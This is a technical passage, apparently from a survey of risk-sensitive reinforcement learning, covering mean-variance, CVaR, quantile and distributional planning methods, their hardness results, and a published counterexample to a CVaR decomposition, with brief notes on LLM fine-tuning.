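Some special cases avoid this difficulty. Xia (2017), in *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, considers only policies with a prescribed mean return from every state. The first term in Sobel's formula then depends only on the current state and action, so minimizing variance becomes an ordinary planning problem with discount factor γ². For undiscounted problems that end at a target state, Piribauer and colleagues find, in polynomial time, the lowest-variance policy among those that maximize the mean. Both methods hold the mean fixed, so neither can be used to choose how much mean return to give up for lower variance.

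### A plan that the agent abandons

Suppose a fair coin pays 0 or 10, and after winning 10 the agent may take 4 more. Let β = −1.

| Plan after winning 10 | Possible returns | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the 4 | 0 or 10 | 5 | 25 | −7.5 |
| Take the 4 | 0 or 14 | 7 | 49 | −17.5 |

The best plan at the start is to refuse the 4. But once the agent has won, it chooses between a certain 10 and a certain 14. Neither has any variance, so an agent that reapplies the formula takes the 4 and ends up following the plan that scored −17.5.

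Adding the reward so far to the state is not enough to trade average return against variance, though it was enough to plan with square-root utility. After the agent has won 10, whether 4 more would help the original score depends on the mean return of the whole plan, including the branch in which the coin paid nothing.

If the agent could also throw money away, the best initial plan would be to discard 8 of the 10, giving returns of 0 or 2 and a score of 0.5. More generally, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) explain in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* that a decision maker who receives unexpectedly large early rewards may actively seek losses to keep the variance down.

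### More reward can lower the score

The coin example also shows that mean minus variance is not monotone. Taking the 4 never leaves the agent with less and sometimes leaves it with more, yet the plan scores worse. Even a gamble that pays 1 or 15 scores only −16.5, although it pays more than the original gamble whichever way the coin falls. Entropic risk never penalizes a plan for paying more, because exponential utility always increases with reward.

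A short calculation shows when the problem arises. Take an outcome with probability p and reward r, and raise its reward by a small amount ε. The mean rises by pε and the variance by about 2pε(r − mean), so the score changes by

pε × [1 − |β|(r − mean)]

This is negative whenever r is more than 1/|β| above the mean. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sets out this limit and repeats a well-known example by Maccheroni and colleagues. One investment pays 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another pays 1, 2, 3 or 5 with equal probability. With a penalty equal to the full variance (β = −2), the first scores 1.25 and the second only 0.56.

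Maccheroni and colleagues proposed a fix that in effect ignores any reward above a cutoff. In this example the cutoff is 2.5, so the two investments get the same score. Wang and colleagues object that a rational investor would always choose the second. Their version gives every outcome positive weight, so any improvement raises the score.

### How hard the optimization is

Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy for a problem with a fixed number of steps has a mean return of at least some target and a variance no greater than some limit. An algorithm that always answered this question in polynomial time would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

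The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. The 2011 version calls this problem subset sum, while the published version, *Algorithmic aspects of mean–variance optimization in Markov decision processes* (2013), uses the more common name, partition. The proof turns it into a decision process that begins with a coin flip. On tails, the episode ends with a return of 0. On heads, the agent chooses whether to gain or lose each number in the list. The variance is zero only if the heads branch also returns exactly 0, which requires the gains to equal the losses. With the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 8, for example, the agent can gain 3 and 8 and lose 5 and 6. Any algorithm that can tell whether a zero-variance policy exists can therefore solve the partition problem.

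The same construction works for a variance penalty. With β = −1 and a guaranteed reward of 2 added at the end of the heads branch, the score reaches its maximum of 0.5 only if the gains and losses cancel.

This theorem covers policies that use the reward so far or the entire history, with or without randomization. A second theorem shows that the problem is strongly NP-hard for policies that use only the time and the current state, again with or without randomization. Strongly NP-hard means that the problem stays hard even when all the numbers are small. The proof uses only rewards of 0, 1 and −1.

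For policies that can use the reward so far, the problem is easier when rewards are small whole numbers. If each reward is a whole number between −K and K, the total reward R after T steps has at most 2KT + 1 possible values, and a planner can keep a table of them. Mannor and Tsitsiklis use such a table to determine whether a zero-variance policy exists. For other variance limits, they give only an approximation, to any chosen accuracy. Linear programming can handle the means of R and R² because both are linear in how often a policy visits each combination of state and total so far. Variance is the mean of R² minus the square of the mean of R, and the squared term makes the set of achievable mean-variance pairs non-convex.

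The problem is harder without a fixed time limit. Piribauer and colleagues study the penalized score when rewards are never negative and an episode lasts until it reaches a target state. Deciding whether the best score exceeds a given number is EXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists, even if P = NP. The best policy tracks the accumulated reward up to a certain bound and, beyond it, minimizes the expected reward still to come, so optimal agents throughout this class of problems seek losses after enough good luck.

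### What later algorithms solve

Recent methods exploit the fact that variance is itself the result of a minimization:

variance of R = min over y of E[(R − y)²]

The minimum is at y = E[R]. The best score is therefore the maximum, over both y and the policy, of E[R − (|β|/2)(R − y)²]. For a fixed y, this is an ordinary expected utility, which dynamic programming can handle, so only the search over the single number y remains. The maximization formula for CVaR has the same structure.

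In the coin example, an agent that keeps y fixed at 5, the mean of the original plan, refuses the 4 even after winning, because refusing scores 10 − (10 − 5)²/2 = −2.5 and accepting scores 14 − (14 − 5)²/2 = −26.5. The inconsistency arises when an agent recalculates y after the coin lands.

Xia and Ma (2023), in *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, apply this idea to processes that run forever without discounting. They assume that the process settles into a single long-run pattern under every policy. For each y they try, they solve an ordinary planning problem, and the solution rules out an interval of other values. The method always finds the global optimum, but in the worst case it must solve slightly more than twice as many planning problems as there are policies. It can be much faster in practice. In an inventory problem with 120 policies, it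 needed 6 rounds and found a cost of 4.50, while Xia's earlier method could get stuck at local optima with costs of 5.38 and 6.38.

This result doesn't contradict the hardness theorems, because it concerns the long-run variance of the reward at a single step, not the variance of the total reward. Unlike Howard and Matheson's gain per step, this variance doesn't depend on whether bad rewards come in runs. For example, it is 4 when each reward is an independent fair coin flip between 0 and 4, and also when 0s and 4s are equally common but come in long stretches.

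Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, study the variance of total reward over a fixed number of steps. Their state includes a number y minus the reward so far. The algorithm sets y to the current policy's mean total reward, finds the best policy for that y, and repeats. It stops after finitely many rounds, but in general only at a local optimum. To guarantee a global optimum, they require states and actions to form convex sets, and rewards and transitions to be linear in the states and actions. Portfolio selection meets these conditions, and in a four-period example the algorithm reached the known best solution from five different starting values. Inventory management doesn't meet them, and there the algorithm found only local optima. Text doesn't meet them either, because it is made of discrete tokens.

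### One response per prompt

The partition proof needs a series of rewards that add up and a chance event before them, and a single prompt in single-turn fine-tuning has neither. As with the other risk measures, always giving the best response also achieves the best score. Finding that response may be extremely difficult, for example if the grader rewards solutions to a partition problem, but maximizing the mean would then be just as hard. Variance adds no difficulty of its own if it is measured separately for each prompt. If it is pooled over prompts, the random choice of prompt would act as the chance event.

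The failure of monotonicity survives, because it needs only one distribution of rewards and no sequence of decisions. It does not change which response is best, but it can stop training from getting there. Training starts from a model that gives many different responses and changes their probabilities gradually. With a variance penalty, the policy gradient gives each response the advantage

d − (|β|/2)(d² − variance)

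where d is the response's reward minus the mean. (The mean is unknown in practice, and an unbiased estimate of this gradient needs two independent samples.) The advantage rises with reward only until the reward is 1/|β| above the mean, and then it falls.

For the earlier distribution of harmful, adequate and good answers, with rewards of −4, 1 and 2, this approach gives advantages of −14.94, 1.56 and 1.86 at β = −1. Training therefore strongly discourages harmful answers and still favors good ones over adequate ones, as a developer would want.

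Now suppose 95% of a model's responses earn a reward of 1 and the other 5%, the excellent ones, earn 6. The variance penalty changes the advantage of an excellent response from 4.75 to −5.94, so training makes excellent responses rarer. If p is their probability, the score is 1 − 7.5p + 12.5p², which falls until p reaches 0.3 and then rises. Training therefore moves a model that starts below 30% toward never giving an excellent response, which scores 1, even though always giving one would score 6.

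The danger depends on the scale of the rewards. If a grader awards only 0 or 1, a correct response always has a higher advantage than a wrong one as long as |β| is below 2, so that the penalty is less than the full variance. At |β| = 4, training would push a model with a pass rate below 25% toward always failing. With more than two reward levels, keeping |β| times the range of rewards below 1 rules out any reversal in which a better response gets a lower advantage than a worse one. There is no such guarantee for a reward model with no fixed upper limit, and occasional outstanding responses are the most at risk.

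## What goes wrong when planning for quantiles and worst-case averages?

A variance penalty counts unusually good outcomes against a policy. Quantiles and CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes, don't have this fault, because raising a reward can never lower either of them. They are also easy to interpret. *Quantile Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Zhong and Brandeau, 2017) gives the example of a cloud-computing company that aims to satisfy 99% of its customers, which amounts to maximizing a 0.01 quantile. But both measures complicate planning, and from 2015 to 2023 a popular planning method for CVaR relied on a false equation.

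### Why CVaR displaced the quantile

Bank regulators built the quantile (value at risk) into their capital rules in 1996, and by 2019 CVaR had become their standard. The quantile doesn't measure how bad the worst outcomes are, and it can make a diversified portfolio look riskier than a concentrated one.

Suppose a loan earns 5 with probability 0.96 and loses 100 with probability 0.04, and let α = 0.05. The quantile is 5, because a default is rarer than α. Splitting the same money between two independent loans of this kind raises the chance of at least one default to 7.8%, which exceeds α, so the quantile drops to −47.5. Most people would still call the split safer, and its CVaR is better, at −49 compared with −79 for the single loan.

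A risk measure is coherent if it meets four conditions. Higher rewards never lower its value, adding a fixed amount to every reward raises the value by that amount, doubling every reward doubles the value, and the value of two gambles combined is at least the sum of their individual values. CVaR meets all four, but the quantile fails the last. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz add that CVaR is the smallest convex risk measure that dominates value at risk. In terms of rewards, it is the least pessimistic of the measures that never penalize diversification and never exceed the quantile.

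What makes CVaR usable in optimization is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula from the first section:

CVaR = max over η of { η − (1/α) E[max(η − R, 0)] }

Here η is a threshold, and max(η − R, 0) is the shortfall, or how far the return R falls below it. Raising η by a small ε adds ε to the first term and ε × P(R < η) to the expected shortfall. The expression therefore grows until the probability of missing the threshold reaches α, which happens at the quantile. At that point, the expected shortfall divided by α is the average shortfall over the worst fraction α, and subtracting it from η leaves the average return over that fraction. If α = 0.2, then for the responses that earn −4, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, a threshold of 1 gives 1 − (0.1 × 5)/0.2 = −1.5, which is higher than the −2 and −4 given by thresholds of 0 and 2.

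Because the formula contains an ordinary expectation, it is a starting point both for planning and for estimating CVaR gradients from samples.

### Tracking the shortfall

In the earlier two-step problem, a fair coin pays 0 or 4, and the agent then chooses between a sure 1 and a second flip for 0 or 3. With α = 0.7, the four possible plans score as follows.

| Choice after winning 0 | Choice after winning 4 | CVaR of the total |
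|---|---|---|
| sure 1 | sure 1 | 2.14 |
| sure 1 | flip | 1.86 |
| flip | sure 1 | 2.50 |
| flip | flip | 2.21 |

The best plan is to gamble after bad luck and play safe after good luck, although the options are the same in both cases. An optimal policy for CVaR may therefore depend on history. An agent may also abandon the optimal policy if it reapplies CVaR partway through. After winning 0, an agent that applies CVaR at α = 0.7 to what remains values the flip at 0.86 and prefers the sure 1. If it takes the sure 1 after either result, it ends up with the worse plan, worth 2.14.

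Bäuerle and Ott solved the planning problem in 2011 by adding the reward so far to the state. The planner wants the best combination of a policy and a threshold η, and it can take these two maxima in either order. For a fixed η, the best policy is the one with the smallest expected shortfall. Let y be the amount still needed to reach the threshold, and D(s, y) the smallest expected shortfall attainable from state s. Then, without discounting,

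D(s, y) = min over actions of E[D(s′, y − r)]

with D = max(y, 0) after the last step. This is ordinary dynamic programming with one more state variable.

In the coin example, the best threshold is 5. After winning 0, the agent still needs 5. The sure 1 would leave it 4 short and the flip 3.5 short on average, so it flips. After winning 4, it needs only 1, so it takes the sure 1. The plan's expected shortfall is 1.75, which makes the average over the worst 70% of outcomes 5 − 1.75/0.7 = 2.50. As long as the agent keeps the threshold at 5, it has no reason to change the plan.

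Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give the general version for discounted rewards, where the state must also include the current discount γᵗ. They prove that a best threshold exists and that repeating the recursion from a lower and an upper bound converges to the right values. The search over η has to cover the whole range because different policies can produce separate peaks. If there are finitely many possible returns, trying each one as η is enough.

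The variable y complicates planning because it can be any real number. A planner has to approximate it on a grid, and a suitable grid depends on the size of the rewards and the length of the episode.

### Tracking the risk level

Chow, Tamar and colleagues proposed a different extra variable in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015). Their method starts by describing CVaR as a contest with an adversary, much like the one for entropic risk. The adversary reweights the possible outcomes to make the mean as low as possible. There is no penalty for reweighting, but the adversary can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most 1/α.

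For a policy that is already fixed, the adversary can do its reweighting in stages. It first changes the probability of each next state s from p(s) to ζ(s), and then reweights what happens after s. The more of its allowance it uses on reaching a state, the less it has left there, so

CVaR at level α = min over ζ of Σ ζ(s) × (CVaR from s at level αζ(s)/p(s))

where no ζ(s) may exceed p(s)/α. Pflug and Pichler proved this decomposition. In the coin example, the worst 70% of outcomes under the best plan includes everything that follows winning 0 and two fifths of what follows winning 4. The risk level therefore becomes 1 after the bad result and 0.4 after the good one. At level 1, CVaR is the mean, which favors the flip. At level 0.4 the flip is worth 0, so the sure 1 is better.

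Chow and colleagues turned this into a planning method by choosing the best action separately for every combination of state and risk level. The method was attractive because a risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so the same grid suits every problem, and because a single table was supposed to give the best policy for every starting level. In the coin example, the method gives the correct answer of 2.50. Other researchers adopted it widely, including for motion planning in automated vehicles.

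### The counterexample

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that the method is wrong in general, using a problem with a single decision. A fair coin puts the agent in state A or state B. State B gives a reward of 10. In state A, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that yields −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. Let α = 0.5.

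If the agent takes the sure 0, the worst half of outcomes consists of the visits to A, and CVaR is 0. If it gambles, it gets −50 with probability 0.2, 10 with probability 0.5 and 100 with probability 0.3. The worst half then contains all the losses of 50 and some of the 10s, and CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. Choosing at random between the two actions doesn't help, so the best attainable value is 0.

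Suppose the adversary puts weight ζ on state A and 1 − ζ on state B. Since α and the probability of A are both 0.5, the risk level in A is also ζ.

| Weight ζ on state A | Gamble | Sure 0 | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Lowest value over all ζ | −14 | 0 | 4 |

The correct calculation finds the lowest value for each action and then takes the higher of the two, which is 0. The method of Chow and colleagues takes the better action for each ζ and then finds the lowest value, which is 4. No policy achieves 4. That figure comes from letting the agent take the sure 0 when ζ is below 0.6 and gamble when ζ is above it. An agent in state A can't do this, because ζ is part of the calculation, not an event it can observe.

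In the original problem, the agent commits to a policy and the adversary responds. Swapping the maximum and the minimum lets the agent respond to the adversary instead. Moving second can't hurt the agent, so the swap never lowers the value. It leaves the value unchanged only if the problem has a saddle point, a pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. Chow and colleagues assumed that a saddle point always exists. A finer grid of risk levels doesn't help, because 4 is already the exact solution to the swapped problem.

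Evaluating a fixed policy still works because it involves no maximum. The adversary minimizes over states and then within each state, which is equivalent to a single minimization over both. Hau and colleagues suspect that this is why the error went unnoticed for so long. Their result also does not affect the shortfall method, which only swaps the order of two maxima. In the example, that method gives the correct answer of 0 for any threshold between 0 and 10. The counterexample requires only a random state followed by one decision, and a batch of prompts with one response each has the same structure.

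A second example from the same work shows that the method can also choose a poor policy, which does more harm than an inflated value alone. State B now pays 200, and state A offers three actions: a sure 0, a moderate gamble that pays −100 or 400 with equal probability, and a large gamble that pays −600 with probability 0.25 and 600 with probability 0.75. At α = 0.5, the method computes a value of 100 and chooses either the sure 0 or the large gamble, each of which has a true CVaR of 0. The moderate gamble would give 50, but the method does not select it at any risk level. Hau and colleagues can make the loss from the wrong choice arbitrarily large by scaling up the payoffs, and they can construct such failures for any α between 0 and 1.

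### One policy for every starting level

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, use the second example to explain why the computed value is too high. Suppose the policy takes the large gamble when the risk level is above 0.5 and the sure 0 otherwise. The agent arrives in state A at level 0.5, so it always takes the sure 0. The visits to A then make up the worst half of its outcomes. To put all the weight on those visits, the adversary has to raise the risk level in A to 1. But at level 1 the policy takes the large gamble, whose mean is 300, so the step-by-step calculation replaces the true worst case with a much better one. Godbout and Durand prove that, for policies driven by the risk level, the computed value is never below the true CVaR.

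They also prove that no planning algorithm can produce the promised single policy. In the same example, the CVaR of each action depends on the starting level as follows.

| Starting level α | Sure 0 | Moderate gamble | Large gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | −100 | −200 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 67 | 100 | 133 |

The best action is the sure 0 at an initial risk level of 0.25, the moderate gamble at 0.5 and the large gamble at 0.75. In all three cases, the decomposition for the best action gives a risk level of exactly 0.5 on arrival in state A. A policy that depends only on the state and the current risk level would have to take three different actions for the same state and risk level.

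Tracking the risk level may still be enough when planning for a single starting level. At α = 0.5, it is optimal to take the moderate gamble at levels of 0.5 and above and the sure 0 below that, and the step-by-step calculation correctly values this policy at 50. Godbout and Durand leave open whether such a policy always exists. Even when it does, a planner that maximizes the computed value can instead choose a policy whose computed value is too high, as happens here.

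They advise developers to train a separate policy for each risk level of interest, and they think the shortfall method has the same restriction. It does when the planner solves for a single threshold. But α appears only in the final search over η, not in the recursion for D, so a planner that has computed D for all values of y can find the best policy for every α. The practical obstacle is the size of the table of D values.

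### A failure without any decision

Entropic value at risk gives the adversary a different limit. It can choose any reweighting whose KL divergence from the true probabilities is at most log(1/α). With entropic risk the adversary pays for divergence, whereas here it has a fixed budget. An equivalent definition, in terms of the entropic risk of the earlier sections, is

max over β < 0 of { entropic risk at β − log(1/α)/|β| }

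In 2022, Ni and Lai proposed a decomposition for this measure that updates the risk level by the same rule as for CVaR. Hau and colleagues show that it fails even when the policy is fixed. Suppose two equally likely states pay 1 and 0, with no actions to choose, and α = 0.75. The KL budget lets the adversary raise the probability of the bad state from 0.50 to 0.86, so the true value is 0.14. But Ni and Lai's rule requires the risk level in each state to be at most 1, which limits any increase in probability to a factor of 1/α. The bad state's probability then reaches only 0.67, and the formula gives 0.33, which is the CVaR.

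Hau and colleagues derive a correct decomposition from the fact that KL divergence adds up over stages. The adversary uses part of its budget to change the state probabilities and the rest, on average, to make changes within the states. This corrects the evaluation of a fixed policy, but choosing the best policy still fails for the same reason as with CVaR.

### Why quantiles escape

An agent that maximizes the α-quantile wants the highest return that it can miss with probability no greater than α. It can treat α as a budget of permitted failure and divide it among the possible next states. If it allows a failure probability of q(s′) after reaching s′, then

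V(s, α) = max over actions and q of min over next states with q(s′) < 1 of { r + V(s′, q(s′)) }

subject to Σ p(s′)q(s′) ≤ α. Setting q(s′) = 1 means giving up on that branch, so the minimum leaves it out. This is the recursion of Li and colleagues.

The formula looks like the one for CVaR, except that the agent, rather than an adversary, divides the budget. Choosing a policy and choosing a division are both maximizations, so they can be done in either order. The remaining minimum over next states causes no problem either, because the agent chooses its action separately in each state. A single policy that sees only the state and the current risk level can therefore be optimal for every starting level, which Godbout and Durand ruled out for CVaR. Randomizing never improves a quantile, so the policy can be deterministic.

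In the problem with two coin flips, the best plans are as follows.

| α | Best quantile | Choice after winning 0 | Choice after winning 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | sure 1 | either |
| 0.4 | 3 | flip | either |
| 0.6 | 5 | either | sure 1 |
| 0.8 | 7 | either | flip |

At α = 0.6, the agent can accept a total failure probability of 0.6. Giving up the branch in which it wins 0 uses 0.5 of this. The remaining 0.1 allows a failure probability of 0.2 after winning 4. A coin flip fails with probability 0.5, so the agent takes the sure 1. Li and colleagues describe the current quantile level as a summary of the agent's history. The level falls after good results, which makes the agent more cautious, and rises after bad ones, which makes it bolder.

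The entries marked "either" show a weakness of the quantile objective. Once the agent has given up on a branch, the objective ranks all actions there equally. If the agent had another action that lost 1,000 after winning 0, taking it would leave the 0.6 quantile at 5. CVaR also ranks some actions equally, but only when their outcomes are good enough to fall outside the worst fraction α.

Like CVaR, quantiles are time-inconsistent if the agent keeps applying the same level. At α = 0.4, the best plan takes the flip after winning 0. An agent that reapplies the 0.4 quantile at that point values the flip at 0 and takes the sure 1 instead, which lowers the whole plan's quantile from 3 to 1. Li and colleagues prove a weaker kind of consistency. If one plan is at least as good as another at every quantile level after each possible first step, it is also at least as good at the start.

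When rewards are whole numbers between −K and K, planning over T steps with S states and A actions takes time proportional to A × S × T × max(KT, S). With other rewards, the table can grow exponentially, so Li and colleagues suggest rounding the rewards or storing values only at evenly spaced levels, for example 10,000 of them. They also recommend using the table to check whether a risk measure is worth using, by comparing the best attainable quantiles with those of the policy that maximizes the mean.

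The theorem of Li and colleagues needed a correction. They define the quantile as the lowest value that qualifies when several do, but Hau and colleagues show that the recursion as written computes the highest. For example, a coin flip for 0 or 3 has no unique median, since every number from 0 to 3 has at least half the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it. The lowest median is 0. But at α = 0.5 the recursion permits the agent to give up on the losing side, which uses exactly the whole budget, and the result is 3. Hau and colleagues show that computing the lowest quantile requires a strict budget constraint, Σ p(s′)q(s′) < α. The pseudocode of Li and colleagues resolves the tie downwards and gives 0. The two definitions differ only when some cumulative probability equals α exactly, which is most likely when rewards take few values.

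Li and colleagues also extended their recursion to a measure they call CVaR, but it averages the outcomes above the quantile. Those would be the worst outcomes if they were costs, but Li and colleagues maximize rewards, so they are the best outcomes, and an agent that followed this version would seek risk.

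## Does learning the whole return distribution make more criteria solvable?

Ordinary methods estimate only the mean return in each state, while distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution, which determines the value of every risk measure. This makes variance, quantiles and CVaR easier to estimate for a given policy, but it helps much less with finding the best policy under these criteria.

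### Storing a distribution

Under a fixed policy, let Z(s) be the random return from state s. The distributional Bellman equation is

Z(s) = r + γZ(s′), in distribution

To apply it, a planner takes the distribution at each possible next state s′, multiplies its outcomes by γ, adds the reward, and mixes the results according to the transition probabilities. In the earlier two-step problem, a fair coin flip gives a reward of 0 or 4, and the agent can then flip again for 0 or 3. If the agent always flips again, the return from the second step is 0 or 3, and the return from the start is 0, 3, 4 or 7 with equal probability. The number of possible returns can double at every step, so problems with many steps need an approximation.

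*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) introduced C51, an algorithm that learns a probability for each of 51 fixed, evenly spaced returns, called bins. After the shrinking and shifting, outcomes usually land between bins, so a projection splits each outcome's probability between the two nearest ones. With bins at 0, 2, 4 and so on, the probability of a return of 3 is split equally between 2 and 4. This keeps the mean of the 0-or-3 flip at 1.5 but lowers its CVaR at α = 0.7 from 0.86 to 0.57.

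In 2018 Dabney and colleagues fixed the probabilities and learned the returns. Their network outputs K values, each with probability 1/K. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives the quantile levels these values estimate as τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2K). The network learns the values by quantile regression. In its simplest form, an estimate rises by step size × τ when a sampled return is above it and falls by step size × (1 − τ) when the return is below it. The rises and falls balance when a fraction τ of returns lies below the estimate. Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule also weights errors by their sign, but its updates depend on the size of the error too, so it finds an expectile instead of a quantile.

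An agent can compute any risk measure from these K values. For the responses that earn −4, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, ten quantile estimates would be one −4, six 1s and three 2s. The average of the lowest two is −1.5, which is the CVaR at α = 0.2. *Federated Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Critic Regularization* (2026) estimates CVaR from the lower quantiles in this way and adds a weighted CVaR advantage to the ordinary advantage.

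C51 is not risk-sensitive, because it chooses the action whose return distribution has the highest mean, as the pseudocode in *On Practical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows. It still outperformed DQN, the standard network for learning mean values, in all five Atari games on which Bellemare and colleagues compared different numbers of bins. A version that learned a single probability beat DQN in three of the five. Learning a distribution can therefore improve scores even when actions are chosen by their means alone, so better scores from a distributional method are not evidence that it handles risk.

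### What can be estimated exactly

Some statistics don't need the whole distribution. Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, call a set of statistics Bellman closed if its values at one state follow from the rewards and the same statistics at the next states. The mean is closed on its own. The mean and the second moment are closed together, because for a given reward and next state

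E[(r + γZ)²] = r² + 2rγE[Z] + γ²E[Z²]

This is why Sobel could compute the variance of a fixed policy. Without discounting, the only closed sets of expected utilities are those built from the functions xᵏ exp(βx), up to linear combinations, where β is fixed and k runs from 0 up to some limit. Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary moments, and using only k = 0 gives exponential utility. With discounting, essentially only the moments remain.

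The median is not closed. Suppose the agent reaches state A with probability 0.6 and state B with probability 0.4, and B always returns 10. If A always returns 5, the overall median is 5. If A instead returns 5 with probability 0.6 and 20 with probability 0.4, its own median is still 5, but the overall median becomes 10. *Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024) proves that no finite list of additional statistics would make quantiles closed. The maximum and minimum can be closed.

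For quantiles and CVaR, then, a method has to pass back an approximate distribution. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) bounds the resulting error for undiscounted problems with T steps. It measures error by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average gap between corresponding quantiles of two distributions. If returns span a range Δ, approximating a distribution by K quantiles adds an error of at most Δ/(2K) at each step, so the total is at most TΔ/(2K). Δ can itself grow in proportion to T, so the bound can grow as T².

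For CVaR, the bound must be multiplied by 1/α, because the error may fall entirely within the worst outcomes. With 70 coin flips that each pay 0 or 1, and 1,000 quantiles, the bound is 2.45 for the distribution and 24.5 for CVaR at α = 0.1. In an experiment on this problem, Marthe and colleagues found that the CVaR error was several times smaller than the bound but still grew quadratically with the number of flips. Increasing the number of quantiles, K, reduces the error in proportion, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the available computing power.

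### Why optimization is harder

Suppose a planner stores every return distribution exactly. It works backwards, choosing in each state the action whose return distribution scores best on some criterion, and passes that distribution back to the earlier states. In the two-step problem with CVaR at α = 0.7, this planner chooses the plan worth 2.14, although the best plan is worth 2.50.

Marthe and colleagues prove that, with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the only continuous criteria this procedure always optimizes are the mean, exponential utility, and criteria that rank distributions in the same way as one of these. A criterion is continuous here if a small change in the return distribution, measured by Wasserstein distance, changes its value only slightly. Ordinary dynamic programming already handles the mean and exponential utility, so passing back whole distributions doesn't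 make any more continuous criteria solvable in this setting.

The proof derives two requirements from the structure of the problem. Suppose an agent may reach a state where it chooses between return distributions ν₁ and ν₂, and otherwise ends up with a third distribution, ν₃. The planner makes this choice without taking ν₃ into account. The choice is always right only if mixing each option with ν₃ in the same proportion never reverses their ranking, whatever ν₃ is. Marthe and colleagues call this the independence property. CVaR violates it in the example above. On its own, the 0-or-3 flip has a CVaR of 0.86, which is worse than the sure 1. When each is mixed half and half with a certain return of 5, the flip is better, with a CVaR of 2.50 against 2.14.

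Von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theorem implies that any continuous criterion with the independence property ranks distributions by E[f(R)] for some function f. This rules out CVaR and mean minus variance but still allows every continuous utility function.

The other requirement concerns rewards that the agent has already collected. The planner again ignores these, so adding the same amount to every outcome must not reverse the ranking. Square-root utility fails this requirement, as the two-step problem showed. Only linear and exponential utility functions meet it, by the derivation from Howard and Matheson's assumption that guaranteed amounts don't affect choices. The theorem shows that every continuous criterion suited to this kind of planning must satisfy that assumption.

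The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in every problem, so choosing actions by CVaR may still work well in a particular one. Marthe and colleagues note that it sometimes raises the mean return or speeds up learning, which they attribute to a change in exploration. The theorem also doesn't cover discontinuous criteria. Quantiles are discontinuous, but they must still satisfy the independence property, and they don't. The worst-case return is also discontinuous, but it does allow backward planning, as the limit of entropic risk when β goes to minus infinity. With discounting, the ranking must also stay the same when returns are multiplied by γ. The ranking by exponential utility can change, so the mean is the only criterion the theorem still allows.

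### Adding the reward so far

All of this assumes that the planner sees only the original state. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, combine full distributions with the state augmentation that Bäuerle and Ott used for CVaR. They add a quantity called stock, which starts at a value chosen by the designer and changes after each reward to

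new stock = (stock + r)/γ

Without discounting, the stock is the starting value plus the reward so far. The planner keeps a return distribution for each pair of state and stock, and chooses the action that gives the best distribution of stock plus future return. Because this choice can depend on past rewards, the criterion doesn't need to be indifferent to them.

In problems with a limited number of steps, a criterion must still meet two conditions. First, if one policy scores at least as well as another from every starting point, it must also do so when the starting point is random. Second, multiplying all outcomes by the discount factor γ must never reverse a ranking. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that both are necessary, because if either fails, a greedy choice can be wrong even when the planner knows the optimal distributions. For discounted problems that never end, they add a limit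 on how fast the criterion can change (Lipschitz continuity). Adding this limit is sufficient, but nobody knows whether it is necessary.

Every expected utility meets the condition on random starting points. The condition on shrinking holds if f(γx) = kf(x) + (1 − k)f(0) for some constant k between 0 and 1. The following utilities, applied to stock plus return, illustrate the conditions.

| Utility f(x) | Objective | Planning is guaranteed to work for |
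|---|---|---|
| min(x, 0) | CVaR, with a search over the starting stock | limited steps, or endless with discounting |
| −\|x\| | small expected distance from a target | limited steps, or endless with discounting |
| −x² | small expected squared distance from a target | limited steps |
| 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | probability of beating a target | limited steps |
| 1 if x > m, otherwise 0 | probability of beating a target by a margin m | limited steps without discounting |

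CVaR is on this list even though it fails the independence property. Planning for min(x, 0) with a starting stock of −η is the same as the shortfall method, and it still requires searching over η in a separate outer step.

Maximizing the probability of beating a target can fail in problems with no time limit. Suppose an agent can either wait, which earns nothing, or collect a reward of 1 and stop, and its only goal is a return above 0. Waiting one more step doesn't lower the probability of success as long as the agent eventually collects, so waiting and collecting are tied at every step. A planner that breaks every tie in favor of waiting never collects the reward.

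If the number of steps is limited and there is no discounting, the method can optimize any expected utility, including the mean-variance score once its reference point y is fixed. This doesn't conflict with the hardness result of Mannor and Tsitsiklis, because the number of possible stock values can grow exponentially. Most of this ability comes from including the stock in the state, since an ordinary planner with the same augmented state could maximize any of these utilities by treating f(total) as a single reward at the end. Ávila Pires and colleagues find objectives for which the distribution is needed, but these lie outside expected utility, and their examples have a limited number of steps. The method is also flexible in practice. They trained a single agent to play the Atari game Pong and could make it aim for different final scores by changing its starting stock.

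### Distributions over completions

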